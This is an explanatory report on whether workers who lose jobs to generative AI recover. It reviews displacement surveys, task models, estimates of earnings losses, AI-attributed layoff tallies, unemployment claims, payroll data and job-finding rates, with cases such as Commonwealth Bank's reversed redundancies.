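# Job loss from generative AI: do displaced workers recover?

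## What is job displacement, and what would count as recovery?

Job displacement is the loss of a job for reasons to do with the employer, not the worker, such as when a plant closes, a company moves or runs short of orders, or a manager abolishes the position. The US government has surveyed displaced workers every two years since 1984, and economists have followed some groups of them for decades, mostly after factory closures and recessions. Generative AI, software that produces text, code, images or speech on request, raises the same questions for people who answer customers, keep records or write programs.

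Kathryn Sullivan had worked at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia for 25 years when, in late July 2025, the bank told her and 44 other customer-service employees that it no longer needed them. She had spent the previous few years writing scripts and testing answers for the bank's chatbot, Bumblebee, and had expected a new post when that work ended, according to Rose in AAP's *Bank admits 'mistake' over worker who lost job to AI*. In the Finance Sector Union's *CBA's AI debacle a case study in what not to do*, she recalled looking forward to the chatbot because she thought it would take over menial tasks. The union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, and disputed its claim that the chatbot had greatly reduced calls. Calls had gone up after the rollout, according to ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI, then it backtracked*, and the bank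 withdrew the redundancies within weeks. At the bank's annual meeting that October, the chairman said, "We made a mistake." Sullivan told the meeting that some of the jobs on offer were not the ones people had lost.

In July 2026, Uber also cut a tenth of the jobs in its customer-service operation as part of a restructuring meant to "embrace artificial intelligence" (Carey, 2026, *AI Is No Longer Just Assisting Agents*).

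### Who counts as displaced

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026) defines displaced workers as people aged 20 and over who lost or left a job because their plant or company closed or moved, there was too little work for them, or their employer abolished their position or shift. Those who had held the job for at least three years are classed as long-tenured. Technology is not one of the listed reasons. A worker replaced by a chatbot would most likely report an abolished position, as 44.4 percent of the long-tenured workers displaced between 2023 and 2025 did, but so would someone who lost a job in an ordinary reorganization, so the survey can't be used by itself to count the jobs lost to AI.

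Public debate about AI and work often confuses displacement with a fall in hiring. A firm that stops recruiting junior workers does not displace the young people it would have hired. They may be much worse off, but they have no lost job to recover from, and the evidence about them is different. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, found a 14 percent drop since 2022 in the rate at which young people started jobs in occupations highly exposed to AI. TechInformed, reporting on that paper, noted that the result barely reached statistical significance and might reflect people who stayed in their old job, took a different role or went back to school. People who go back to school and stop looking for work are not counted as unemployed.

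Workers can also keep their jobs while their tasks change. In 2021, IKEA introduced a chatbot to handle simple customer inquiries. It retrained 8,500 customer-service workers to advise on interior design and take complicated calls, according to Fortune (2024). Those workers did not lose a job, whether or not they like the new work.

Quitting is far more common than being laid off. US workers quit 3.2 million jobs in June 2026, compared with 1.8 million layoffs and discharges, according to government figures reproduced in Fed Prime Rate's *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey JULY 2026* (2026). Even the second figure includes people fired for misconduct. Many people who quit have another job in mind, so a dataset that mixes them with displaced workers will make job loss look milder than it is.

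### How a technology can add jobs and still cost people theirs

Whether a chatbot leads to layoffs depends on more than what it can do. Economists usually analyze this with a task model, and the standard version comes from Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Automation and New Tasks* (2019). The model treats production as a list of tasks, each done either by people or by machines and software. The displacement effect occurs when a technology becomes able to do some of the human tasks more cheaply, so employers hand those tasks over to it and need fewer people to produce the same output.

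Automation also makes the product cheaper to make. If prices fall, customers buy more of it or spend what they save on something else, and either way demand rises for the tasks that people still do. Economists call this the productivity effect. Its size depends on how much cheaper production gets and how strongly customers respond to lower prices. A chatbot that is barely cheaper than a human agent, for example, displaces people but saves almost nothing. Technology can also create new tasks that people do better than machines, which is called the reinstatement effect.

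A compact way to see the tension is that the total wages an industry pays equal the value it adds multiplied by the share of that value that goes to labor:

$$\text{wages} = \text{value added} \times \text{labor share}$$

In the model, automation always lowers the labor share, but the productivity gain raises value added, so labor demand, the product of the two, can rise or fall. New tasks raise both the labor share and labor demand, but these gains may not keep pace with displacement. Acemoglu and Restrepo decomposed US industry data and attributed the slow growth of employment over the previous three decades to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, weaker reinstatement of labor through new tasks, and slower productivity growth.

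An invented travel-booking industry makes the arithmetic concrete. It employs 1,000 people and sells a million bookings a year. Routine questions occupy 600 of the workers and complicated cases occupy the other 400. A chatbot takes over all the routine questions. At unchanged sales the industry now needs 400 people, a displacement effect of minus 600. The price of a booking then halves, and sales rise by 75 percent. Complicated cases rise in step, so the industry needs 700 people for them, a productivity effect of plus 300. Firms also start to sell something new, trip planning with a human adviser, and this takes another 350 people:

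$$1{,}000 - 600 + 300 + 350 = 1{,}050$$

Employment has gone up by 5 percent, but 600 people lost their positions along the way, and employers don't have to fill the 650 openings with them. Suppose they hire 400 of the 600 and fill the other 250 openings with outsiders who are younger, cost less, or already know how to plan trips. Then 200 of the original workers have no job in the industry, even though it employs more people than before. The increase in employment also depends on how much sales grow. Sales have to rise by 62.5 percent just to keep employment level, and if they rise by only 25 percent, the industry ends up with 850 workers.

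In a real economy, the gap between the two groups can be wider than this because some of the new demand is in other industries and towns. Total employment may therefore look healthy in the same year that a customer-service agent struggles to find work.

The example also assumes that each worker does only one kind of task. If every worker had spent 60 percent of the day on routine questions, the firms could have used the same technology and either moved everyone onto complicated cases as demand grew, roughly as IKEA did, or dismissed 60 percent of them at once.

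### What AI exposure measures

Much of the research on AI and employment starts from exposure, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. Researchers break an occupation into tasks, often using O*NET, a US database of occupations, then judge whether an AI system has relevant capabilities for each task and calculate the share of tasks for which it does. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, stress that these scores do not predict which jobs will disappear, and that exposure is at best often necessary for displacement but not sufficient. In the task model, this is because an exposure score shows where the displacement effect could occur but does not measure customers' demand or new tasks.

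A high AI exposure score does not show whether workers will lose their jobs. In Anthropic's measure, which is based on what people actually use Claude for, customer service representatives scored 70.1 percent, second only to computer programmers at 74.5 percent, The Decoder reported. Commonwealth Bank and IKEA both introduced customer service chatbots, but Commonwealth Bank abolished 45 positions and then reversed the decision, while IKEA retrained thousands of workers. Customer service employees at both companies would get the same score. The measure is also only loosely related to official job forecasts. Each ten-point increase in the score is associated with a projected growth rate only 0.6 points lower through 2034, according to TechInformed.

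The measures also rank occupations differently. Brookings, a research institute in Washington, pointed out in a review of this work that several clerical occupations rank high on exposure but low on current use of AI. The review also raised a problem I think is more serious, which is that exposed occupations differ from others in how much firms over-hired in them during the pandemic, how well they suit remote work, and how much they depend on immigrant labor or are affected by tariffs. When employment in exposed occupations falls, any of these could be the cause. Equitable Growth, another Washington research organization, noted that the scores depend on the methods behind them and that researchers take care not to tie them directly to employment outcomes.

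### Measuring what a job loss costs

Suppose a worker earned $50,000 before a layoff and earns $50,000 again five years later, while similar workers who kept their jobs now earn $58,000. The layoff is still costing the worker $8,000 a year. Economists call a lasting gap of this kind an earnings scar, and comparing the worker's pay before and after the layoff would miss it. When a recession lowers everyone's pay, the same comparison overstates the loss by attributing the whole fall to the layoff.

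The choice of "before" causes trouble too. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1992), in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, followed the quarterly pay of long-serving Pennsylvania workers from 1974 to 1986 and found that it began to slip about three years before a mass layoff, as temporary layoffs became more frequent. With only the final year before the layoff as a baseline, their estimate of the loss would have been nearly 50 percent smaller. They therefore defined the loss as a difference between two expectations:

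$$E(y_{it} \mid D_{is}=1,\ I_{i,s-p}) \;-\; E(y_{it} \mid D_{iv}=0 \text{ for all } v,\ I_{i,s-p})$$

Here $y_{it}$ is what worker $i$ earns at date $t$, $D_{is}=1$ means that the worker lost the job at date $s$, and $I_{i,s-p}$ is the information available about the worker $p$ years earlier, before the events that led to the job loss began. The first term is the expected earnings of someone who loses the job at date $s$. The second is what the same person could have expected to earn if they had not been displaced then or later. Nobody can observe the second term, so researchers estimate it from the earnings of workers with similar histories who kept their jobs.

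Jacobson and colleagues' records showed that a job had ended but not why. To exclude as many quitters as possible, they looked separately at people who left firms whose employment had fallen more than 30 percent below its late-1970s peak. This also weakens the objection that employers lay off their weakest performers, whose pay would have lagged anyway, because a firm that closes most of its operations has little choice about whom to lay off. Workers who left healthier firms, a group that probably included more quitters, caught up within three to five years.

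The estimated earnings loss depends on the comparison group. When Jacobson and colleagues compared displaced workers only with coworkers who had stayed at the same shrinking firms, the loss after five years was $1,200 a quarter instead of $1,500, because those coworkers had fallen behind too.

The choice of comparison group can make a temporary loss look permanent. *Measuring the True Impact of Job Loss on Future Earnings* (Pawel Krolikowski, Cleveland Fed, 2017) simulates 10,000 workers who each earn 10 per period, lose their job with probability 0.15 in any period, and find another at the same wage one period later. Each job loss therefore lowers earnings by 10 once and has no later effect. Yet the standard method, which compares people after their first job loss with people who have never lost a job, shows a permanent loss of 1.5 per period (0.15 × 10), because the first group keeps losing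 jobs at the normal rate while the comparison group, by selection, never loses any. The false loss disappears when displaced workers are compared with everyone who kept a job in the period of the job loss, whatever happened to them later.

*Choosing a Control Group for Displaced Workers* (2017) reports that the same switch, applied to American survey data, cuts the estimated long-run loss from 25 percent to as little as 5 percent. The 5 percent figure is likely too low if one layoff makes the next more likely, because losses from the later layoffs are then part of the loss from the first. In the paper's more complicated simulations, the alternative method gave a lower bound on the loss and the standard method overstated it.

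Average losses hide large differences between workers. In *Adjusters and Casualties*, Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues (2025) studied workers who lost their jobs when West German plants closed between 2000 and 2005. They compared each worker with a synthetic counterpart, made by combining the 20 most similar earnings histories among people of the same sex, education, industry and occupation. Nearly a quarter of the displaced workers went on to earn more than their counterparts. The most common outcome was a loss of about three months' pay in total over five years, and a minority with catastrophic losses accounted for most of the average loss. The researchers acknowledge that the estimate for any single worker is noisy, but the lopsided distribution of losses held up in their checks.

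### What recovery can mean

A displaced worker may have recovered in the sense of holding a job again, earning what the old job would be paying by now, or having days with structure and purpose. Workers often recover in one of these senses but not the others. The reemployment rate, the share of displaced workers who hold a job on the survey date, measures only the first, so a stopgap job at half the pay counts the same as a promotion. In January 2026, about 66 percent of long-tenured displaced workers in the US survey had a job. Of those who had gone from one full-time job to another, only about 49 percent earned as much as before, and that figure compares their new pay with their old pay, not with what the old job would be paying by now.

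Jacobson and colleagues studied Pennsylvania workers who had some wage income in every calendar year, so nobody in the sample spent years out of work. Six years after a mass layoff, these workers still earned $1,500 a quarter less than expected, a loss equal to 25 percent of their pay before the layoff.

Wage records don't cover structure, purpose or the other things a job gives besides pay, which the social psychologist Marie Jahoda called the latent functions of work. Kathryn Sullivan was 63 when she spoke at the bank's meeting. A worker of that age who decides not to look for another job leaves the labor force, as 15.7 percent of long-tenured displaced workers had done by January 2026. The survey counts people who are glad of the time together with people who have given up.

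## How many workers have lost their jobs to generative AI?

The US survey of displaced workers can't identify which jobs were lost to AI, so researchers have estimated the number from layoff announcements, unemployment benefit claims, and payroll records. The estimates range from more than 200,000 American jobs since 2023 to no detectable effect. Much of the disagreement arises because these records measure different things. Layoff announcements describe planned cuts, while benefit claims cover people who lost a job and did not quickly find another. Payrolls shrink when firms stop hiring as well as when they lay people off.

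### Job cuts that employers blame on AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that employers pay to help laid-off staff find new work, tallies the job cuts that US-based employers announce each month and the reasons they give. Employers announced 75,321 cuts in November 2026, up 71 percent from October, Blumenfeld (2026) reported in *Challenger Report*. They attributed 20,992 of these, or 28 percent, to AI. 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news report on the same tally, gives longer-term totals. Employers attributed 142,393 of the 692,510 cuts announced between January and November to AI, about 21 percent, and 214,218 cuts since 2023, when the firm began to track AI separately. About two-thirds of the AI-attributed cuts since 2023 were announced in 2026.

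The number of announced job cuts attributed to AI in November was more than sixteen times October's, and one company probably accounts for much of the jump. Procter & Gamble said in November that it plans to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm that compiles the counts, named it and the insurer Allstate as companies that tie sizable cuts to AI, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *P&G and Allstate tie job cuts to AI* (2026). Consumer-products makers announced 16,807 cuts that month, their highest total since at least 2012, and Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, led all states with 15,790. Few of the affected workers were out of work by the end of November. Procter & Gamble has until 2030 to meet its target, and it can do part of that without displacing anyone by not replacing people who retire or quit.

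Critics use the term "AI washing" for layoffs that executives blame on AI when the real causes are financial, such as cost-cutting, overhiring during the pandemic or poor results, as Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*. Executives have a motive to do this because investors would rather hear that a company is automating than that it hired too many people in 2021.

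The Challenger figures give some reason to suspect that companies are relabeling some job cuts as AI-related. Compared with the first eleven months of 2025, total announced cuts fell 41 percent while cuts blamed on AI rose 160 percent, or about 88,000, which raised AI's share of the total from under 5 percent to 21 percent. Technology companies announced most of the AI-attributed cuts until November, but their total cuts rose by only about 25,000. Some of the new AI-attributed cuts would probably have happened anyway and been attributed to something else, but the figures don't measure how many.

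Employers who sincerely attribute job cuts to AI can mean different things. Bussewitz (2026), in an Associated Press article about firms that rehire people they laid off, notes that companies' AI-related cuts include positions eliminated to free up money for developing and deploying the technology. Those workers lost their jobs because of AI, but not because software could do their work. In some cases, software proved unable to do the work. Ford said in June that it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers after its AI quality-control tools fell short, and the payments company Klarna resumed recruiting human customer-service agents. Nobody knows how common such reversals are. One way to sort the announcements is to check whether the employer's plan names the work that AI changes, as Challenger and the labor-data company Lightcast call for, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed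 for 112,713 job cuts* (2026).

The tally can also be too low. A small firm that lets two bookkeepers go does not usually announce it, and a large one may prefer not to mention AI. Even so, the 142,393 cuts attributed to AI are less than 1 percent of ordinary layoffs and discharges, which would total about 20 million over eleven months at June's pace of 1.8 million a month.

### Claims for unemployment benefits

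Unemployment insurance claims avoid the problem of employers' motives because nobody asks the employer about AI. Californians who file a claim choose their last occupation from a standard list. *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) matches these occupations to two AI exposure scores. One is based on whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes, and the other on how often people use Claude for it. For each score, the paper sorts claimants into three groups. The top quarter of scores, "high exposure," includes customer service representatives and software developers, and the bottom quarter includes truck drivers and nursing assistants.

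Excluding the pandemic surge, claims from the three groups moved roughly in parallel from 2019 to May 2026, with no clear break after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. High-exposure occupations accounted for 30.3 percent of claims in 2023–25, against 27.8 percent in 2017–19, but Hyman and colleagues found no statistically significant rise in the share. The California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker* (2026) updates the series every month. In its latest reading, for October 2026, high-exposure claims averaged about 49,800 a month over three months on the first score, down from 50,500, and 64,500 on the second, down from 65,800. Both changes were within the normal range.

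If high-exposure claims make up 30 percent of California's roughly 165,000 initial claims a month, the 2.5-percentage-point rise in their share since 2017–19 would amount to about 4,000 extra claims a month. Attributing all of them to AI is generous, since it ignores any growth in the number of people who work in exposed occupations.

Although the state total stayed flat, claims rose in some groups. Claims from college-educated workers in exposed occupations increased after ChatGPT's release and stayed high, as did high-exposure claims in the San Francisco Bay Area and in technology sectors. Technology firms were also cutting staff after their pandemic hiring spree, which could explain much of the early rise but is a weaker explanation for 2025 and 2026. Hyman and colleagues also tested whether their method could detect AI layoffs, and found that high-exposure claims spiked after big layoff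 announcements with a plausible link to AI. The flat state total is therefore some evidence that such layoffs have been few. It isn't conclusive, because the data miss people who find work quickly, leave the labor force or were self-employed, as well as young workers without enough past earnings to qualify. California's benefit is also capped at $450 a week, so a well-paid programmer with savings has little reason to apply.

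Frank and colleagues used nationwide unemployment claims going back to January 2015 to estimate the chance that a worker in each of 22 broad occupational groups was claiming benefits in a given month and state. This risk is usually 20 to 80 percent lower in occupations exposed to AI than in unexposed ones. The gap shrank sharply from early 2022 and disappeared in some quarters of 2023–2025. The risk in exposed occupations began rising months before ChatGPT's release, and it leveled off in the most exposed groups afterwards. Data starting in late 2022 could easily make ChatGPT look responsible for the change.

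Frank and colleagues think interest rates fit the timing better. The Federal Reserve began raising its policy rate eight months before ChatGPT came out. When their model allowed exposed occupations to respond differently to that rate, adding a separate effect for the period after ChatGPT raised R² (the share of variation the model explains) by less than 0.001, and the effect was not significant. Without the interest rate in the model, the same effect was large and highly significant.

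Frank and colleagues' unemployment claims data are strong evidence against treating November 2022 as the moment AI began to affect the job market, but weaker evidence that AI has displaced few people since. The data end in October 2025, before employers announced most of the cuts they have blamed on AI. They also count continuing claims, which rise when people take longer to find work as well as when more people lose jobs. And claims for computer occupations did rise after ChatGPT's release in a few states, including California and Washington, which is roughly where Hyman and colleagues also found a rise.

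24/7 Wall St. reported that new claims for unemployment benefits nationally had fallen to 181,000 a week by early December 2026, the lowest since 1969. Yet payrolls shrank by 6,000 in November, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Payrolls can shrink even when layoffs are rare if firms don't replace the people who leave.

### Payrolls and the fall in hiring

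The most detailed evidence on hiring comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms up to June 2026. After November 2022, total employment at these firms rose about 6 percent, and employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI rose about 4 percent. The paper found no sign of economy-wide displacement.

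The youngest workers fared differently. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed fifths of occupations fell about 11 percent, while in the other three fifths it grew about 10 percent. Had the exposed group kept pace, it would be larger by the amount that gives the study's best-known number:

$$1 - \frac{1 - 0.11}{1 + 0.10} = 1 - \frac{0.89}{1.10} \approx 0.19$$

Workers over 25 in exposed occupations show no comparable gap.

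The gap opened in hiring, so it does not mean that one in five young workers lost a job to AI. In a department with 100 employees aged 22 to 25, 30 might quit, move elsewhere or turn 26 in an ordinary year, and the department would hire 30 more. If it hires only 19, it ends the year with 89, a fall of 11 percent without a layoff. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar pattern. Separation rates, which include layoffs and quits, fell after 2022 for both exposed and unexposed young workers, and at least as much for the exposed. If employers had been replacing their young staff with software, separations should have risen.

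The researchers' sample includes only firms that stayed in the data throughout, so it leaves out workers whose employers went out of business, an omission that matters especially for displacement. The results held up when the researchers allowed firms to enter and leave, but the sample still leans toward large employers and occupations exposed to AI, and the gap is smaller in national surveys.

In *You're (not) Hired*, a US Census Bureau working paper, Tucker finds a similar result in government records that link workers to employers. The paper compares industries within states rather than occupations. Employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in the most exposed fifth fell 12 percent over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because firms hired fewer of them. The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but that rate is hires divided by employment, and employment had shrunk,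 so the number of hires had recovered less.

It is much less certain how much of the hiring gap AI caused, and researchers disagree most about the role of interest rates. Tucker attributes up to a quarter of the relative decline in young people's employment to monetary policy. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers' employment growth was 18 percentage points lower in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates barely changed that figure, but adjusting for its share of college graduates cut it to 9 points. Education could be the real cause, or AI could be having more effect on occupations with more graduates, if chatbots are best at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks.

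The timing also makes it harder to attribute the drop in hiring to generative AI. Tucker finds that hires dropped as soon as ChatGPT appeared, when almost nobody used it at work. Frank and colleagues cite an experiment that gives reason to doubt that employers held back in anticipation. Employers who saw evidence of AI's abilities raised their estimates of how much work it could automate but did not change their hiring plans. They also examined more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles and found that graduates from 2021 onward entered jobs exposed to AI at lower rates than earlier classes, a gap that opened before ChatGPT's release.

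Two findings point toward AI as a cause. The gap in the ADP data kept widening, from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026, long after interest rates had peaked. Young workers' employment also fell in occupations where people mostly use Claude to do tasks for them, but showed no such pattern where people mostly use it to help with tasks, and interest rates would not obviously produce that difference. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim to have measured AI's effect. AI probably explains part of the hiring gap, but no study has yet isolated how much.

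### What a finding of "no effect" leaves open

Other studies find no significant effect. The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research center, saw no significant trend in AI exposure among unemployed Americans. In Denmark, the economists Humlum and Vestergaard combined worker surveys with administrative records and found that firms adopting AI did not significantly change their employment patterns. Their later data, summarized by Frank and colleagues, showed near-universal chatbot use in workplaces that supported it but still no measurable effect on earnings. Employment among young Danes has also declined, but Meng and Chen (2026) report in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* that the decline is no steeper in workplaces that encouraged staff to use AI, which weighs against chatbots as the cause.

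Meng and Chen's main subject is how much job loss such results could fail to detect. Between late 2024 and mid-2026, employed Americans spent 4.1 to 6.3 percent of their working hours using generative AI and reported that it saved them 1.4 to 2.2 percent of those hours. The worst case that Meng and Chen consider is that employers turned every saved hour into fewer jobs. They write the change in employment in an occupation as

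$$\Delta \log L_o = -q\,D\,u_o$$

where $u_o$ is the occupation's exposure, $D u_o$ is the share of its working time that people spend with AI, and $q$ is the fall in employment for each unit of that time. If AI has cost no jobs, $q$ is zero. Workers save about 0.36 of an hour for every hour they use AI, so in the worst case $q$ is 0.36. An occupation that does a fifth of its work with AI would then have about 7 percent fewer jobs than it otherwise would.

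Next they redid the Budget Lab's employment comparison with data from the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey. Between early 2022 and early 2026, employment grew about 1.3 percent more in the more exposed occupations than in the comparison group, but the margin of error ran from 5 percent less to 7.6 percent more. The pessimistic end of that range corresponds to a $q$ of 0.39. If every saved hour had led to job losses, $q$ would be 0.36, so a result that looks like "no effect" is also compatible with that worst case. In a second comparison, the pessimistic end was 0.45 and the worst case was 0.35.

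The gap between 0.39 and 0.36 is small, and it depends on choices that Meng and Chen acknowledge making after they saw the results. One version of the test did rule out the worst case until they raised the number of simulation runs from 499 to almost two million. They also assume that AI use rises in proportion to exposure and that job losses in one occupation do not affect employment in others. If a displaced copywriter takes a warehouse job, employment falls in exposed occupations and rises elsewhere, so the comparison overstates the fall in employment. If AI cut jobs everywhere by the same proportion, the comparison would show no difference. Failing to rule out the worst case is also not evidence that it happened, and their central estimate has exposed occupations growing slightly faster than the rest.

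With about 160 million Americans in work, 1.4 to 2.2 percent of hours corresponds to roughly 2.2 to 3.5 million jobs. At worst, the economy is missing that many jobs, including positions that firms never filled, so the number of displaced workers must be smaller unless every missing job came from a layoff. Layoff counts alone could not rule out 2.2 million AI layoffs, which over three and a half years would be about 52,000 a month, or 3 percent of the usual total. But layoffs on that scale in exposed occupations should have pushed up separation rates, and in the ADP data those fell. The California claims are consistent with at most a few thousand AI layoffs a month in the most populous state, and employers have attributed 214,218 cuts nationwide to AI in almost four years.

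These figures suggest that generative AI has more likely displaced tens or hundreds of thousands of American workers than millions. The low end is possible if AI washing is common and many announced cuts never turn into layoffs. Most of the adjustment researchers have measured so far is in hiring, and it most affects young people who had no job to lose. That could change quickly. The ADP records stop in June 2026, five months before insurers and consumer-goods makers began to announce large AI cuts, which Andy Challenger described as "back in a big way," according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026).

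## Do workers laid off from AI-exposed jobs find new ones?

Most workers laid off from AI-exposed jobs probably find new ones, but they seem to take longer than other displaced workers. The evidence so far comes from a small number of people observed for a short time. The length of their search is hard to interpret without knowing how long others take, so this section starts with displaced workers of every kind.

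The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 7.4 million people displaced between 2023 and 2025, up from 6.3 million in the previous survey, which covered 2021 to 2023. Of these, 3.3 million had held the lost job for at least three years. Applying the survey's percentages to those totals gives approximate head counts for January 2026:

| Status in January 2026 | All displaced workers | Long-tenured displaced workers |
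|---|---|---|
| Working | 67.6% (5.0 million) | 66.1% (2.2 million) |
| Unemployed | 19.3% (1.4 million) | 18.3% (0.6 million) |
| Out of the labor force | 13.1% (1.0 million) | 15.7% (0.5 million) |

The people in the table had between a few weeks and three years to find work before they were interviewed, because their layoffs ranged from January 2023 to December 2025. The share with jobs was almost the same as two years earlier, but the unemployed share of all displaced workers rose from 16.4 percent.

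Pay worsened more than employment did. About 1.6 million long-tenured workers had gone from one full-time job to another, and of those who reported their earnings, about 49 percent made at least as much as before, compared with 62 percent in January 2024. Roughly 800,000 people, or a quarter of all long-tenured displaced workers, were therefore back in full-time work without a pay cut. Inflation probably explains some of the drop from 62 percent, because prices and wages rose so fast in 2021 and 2022 that a worker could match an old salary in dollars and still be able to buy less with it. Employers were also competing hard for staff then, so displaced workers with several offers could turn down the worst one.

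Office workers don't stand out in the occupational figures. About 69 percent of people displaced from sales and office jobs were working again, as were 65 percent of managers and professionals and 65 percent of production and transport workers. The Bureau found little difference between these rates. One possible sign of trouble is that 20.4 percent of people displaced from professional and related occupations were unemployed, more than in the previous survey. But that group includes both nurses and programmers, so a problem specific to AI-exposed jobs could easily go unnoticed.

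### The first follow-up of workers from AI-exposed jobs

The government survey records the occupation each person lost, so researchers can sort displaced workers by AI exposure. The investment bank Goldman Sachs did this in October 2026 with more than 15,000 people who had lost jobs between 2016 and 2025, according to *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Goldman economist Pierfrancesco Mei found that people who had lost an AI-exposed job since 2025 took about a month longer than other displaced workers to find a new one. They were also about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year after the job loss. Mei described these effects as similar in size to those in the bank's study of forty years of technological layoffs.

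Among people displaced from AI-exposed jobs, those aged 35 and over returned to full-time work about five weeks later than other displaced workers, and those under 35 about three weeks later. The younger group also held fewer temporary jobs before returning to full-time work and were less likely to have a second job alongside the new one. These findings are compatible with the fall in hiring of people aged 22 to 25, because Goldman's sample contains only people who had lost a job, and most workers under 35 are past the entry level, where hiring has fallen most.

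The summary line published with Lichtenberg's Fortune article is not good evidence about where displaced workers end up. It suggests that their new jobs are AI-exposed too, but it gives no figure and could just as well refer to the jobs they lost. If most of the new jobs were exposed, many of these workers would count as reemployed while facing the same risk again.

The month's delay is easier to check. The survey doesn't record whether AI cost anyone a job, so "AI-displaced", the coverage's name for these people, claims too much. Workers in exposed occupations also searched longer than others well before ChatGPT. Two economists at the Federal Reserve Board, Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, calculated average monthly job-finding rates between January 2012 and May 2026. The rate was 28.5 percent for workers with low AI exposure in industries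 that had adopted little AI, and 22.9 percent for workers with high exposure in high-adoption industries. If the chance of finding a job stays the same throughout a search, the average search lasts one month divided by that chance:

$$\frac{1}{0.229} - \frac{1}{0.285} \approx 4.4 - 3.5 = 0.9 \text{ months}$$

That gap of nearly four weeks is about as large as Goldman's, and three-quarters of the period it covers came before ChatGPT. The comparison is rough because Ahn and Carollo's figures cover all unemployed people, not only displaced ones. Goldman's sample goes back to 2016, so Mei could have measured the older gap and subtracted it, in which case the extra month is new. If he only compared the two groups since 2025, much of the extra month could be the usual difference in how long it takes to find work as a financial analyst and as a cook.

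The figure for unemployment after a year has less evidence behind it. People displaced in 2025 had been out of their old jobs for between a few weeks and a year when they were interviewed in January 2026. If the layoffs were spread evenly over the year, the average was about six and a half months. Only people who lost their jobs around January 2025 had been out for a full year, so a 10-point gap at one year must come from that small group, from a projection, or from treating everyone displaced in 2025 as a year out.

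An average that includes only completed searches also leaves out the slowest people in both groups. Someone laid off in September and still looking in January has searched for four months so far, but the total could be five months or fifteen. If workers from exposed jobs have more of the very long searches, the true delay is longer than a month.

Goldman's sample also includes few recently displaced workers from AI-exposed jobs. Fifteen thousand people over ten years is about 1,500 a year. If a quarter of those displaced in 2025 came from AI-exposed jobs, Goldman had fewer than 400 of them, and fewer than 200 in each age group if they split evenly. In so small a sample, the difference between a five-week and a three-week delay could easily be chance. Goldman cautioned that it was too early to judge differences by education or geography.

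### Longer searches, not more layoffs

Larger datasets on all unemployed workers also show slower job finding in exposed occupations, and they cover several years instead of one. Unemployment in a group can rise because more people lose their jobs or because the people who have lost them take longer to find new ones. In the standard model that Ahn and Carollo use, the unemployment rate settles at

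$$u = \frac{s}{s + f}$$

where $s$ is the share of employed people who become unemployed each month and $f$ is the job-finding rate. For workers with high exposure in high-adoption industries, $s$ averaged 0.7 percent and $f$ averaged 22.9 percent, which gives an unemployment rate of 3.0 percent. If $f$ fell to 19.9 percent, the rate would rise to 3.4 percent without a single extra layoff.

Kaymak (2026), in the Cleveland Fed paper *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, found that unemployment has risen more in AI-exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among young workers. The Cleveland Fed is one of the regional banks of the US central bank. The rise was mostly because people in those occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, while the rate at which they lost jobs had not increased.

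Ahn and Carollo sorted occupations into four groups by the share of tasks that a language model could help people do in half the time. The top group, which includes software developers, bookkeepers and data entry keyers, makes up 4 percent of the labor force. Its unemployment rate rose 1.4 percentage points after the end of 2022, compared with 0.6 points in the next group and 0.4 points in the two lowest. Most of the rise came from a lower job-finding rate, although job losses in the top group also rose slightly. Unemployment in this group was low to begin with. It has averaged 3.7 percent since 2012, against 7.6 percent in the least exposed group, because workers in the top group lose their jobs less than half as often.

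If AI is responsible, the slowdown should be worse where employers use it. Ahn and Carollo measured an industry's AI adoption by how often its job advertisements mention AI skills. Using data from 2023 onward, they compared unemployed people who were alike in age, sex, education and the number of vacancies per job seeker in their occupation. In any given month, workers with high exposure in high-adoption industries were 7.7 percentage points less likely to find a job than workers with low exposure in low-adoption industries. For workers with high exposure in low-adoption industries, the difference was 2.3 points.

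That ordering is consistent with an AI effect but doesn't establish one, because the comparison starts in 2023 and so can't separate a new disadvantage from an old one. The raw difference in job-finding rates between the high-high and low-low groups has averaged 5.6 points since 2012. The high-adoption industries also include software, which hired heavily during the pandemic and then stopped. Exposure, adoption and all the other characteristics combined explain less than 1 percent of the variation in who finds a job in a given month.

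In *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates*, Richmond Fed economists Borovičková and Macaluso (2026) sort the unemployed by work history. About 55 percent of the population is almost always employed, and 14 percent is strongly attached to work but loses jobs more often. The rest are often out of the labor force. Between November 2022 and September 2025, the job-finding rate fell 13 points for the first group and 2 points for the second. It fell modestly for new entrants to the labor market, less than for people who had lost or quit a job.

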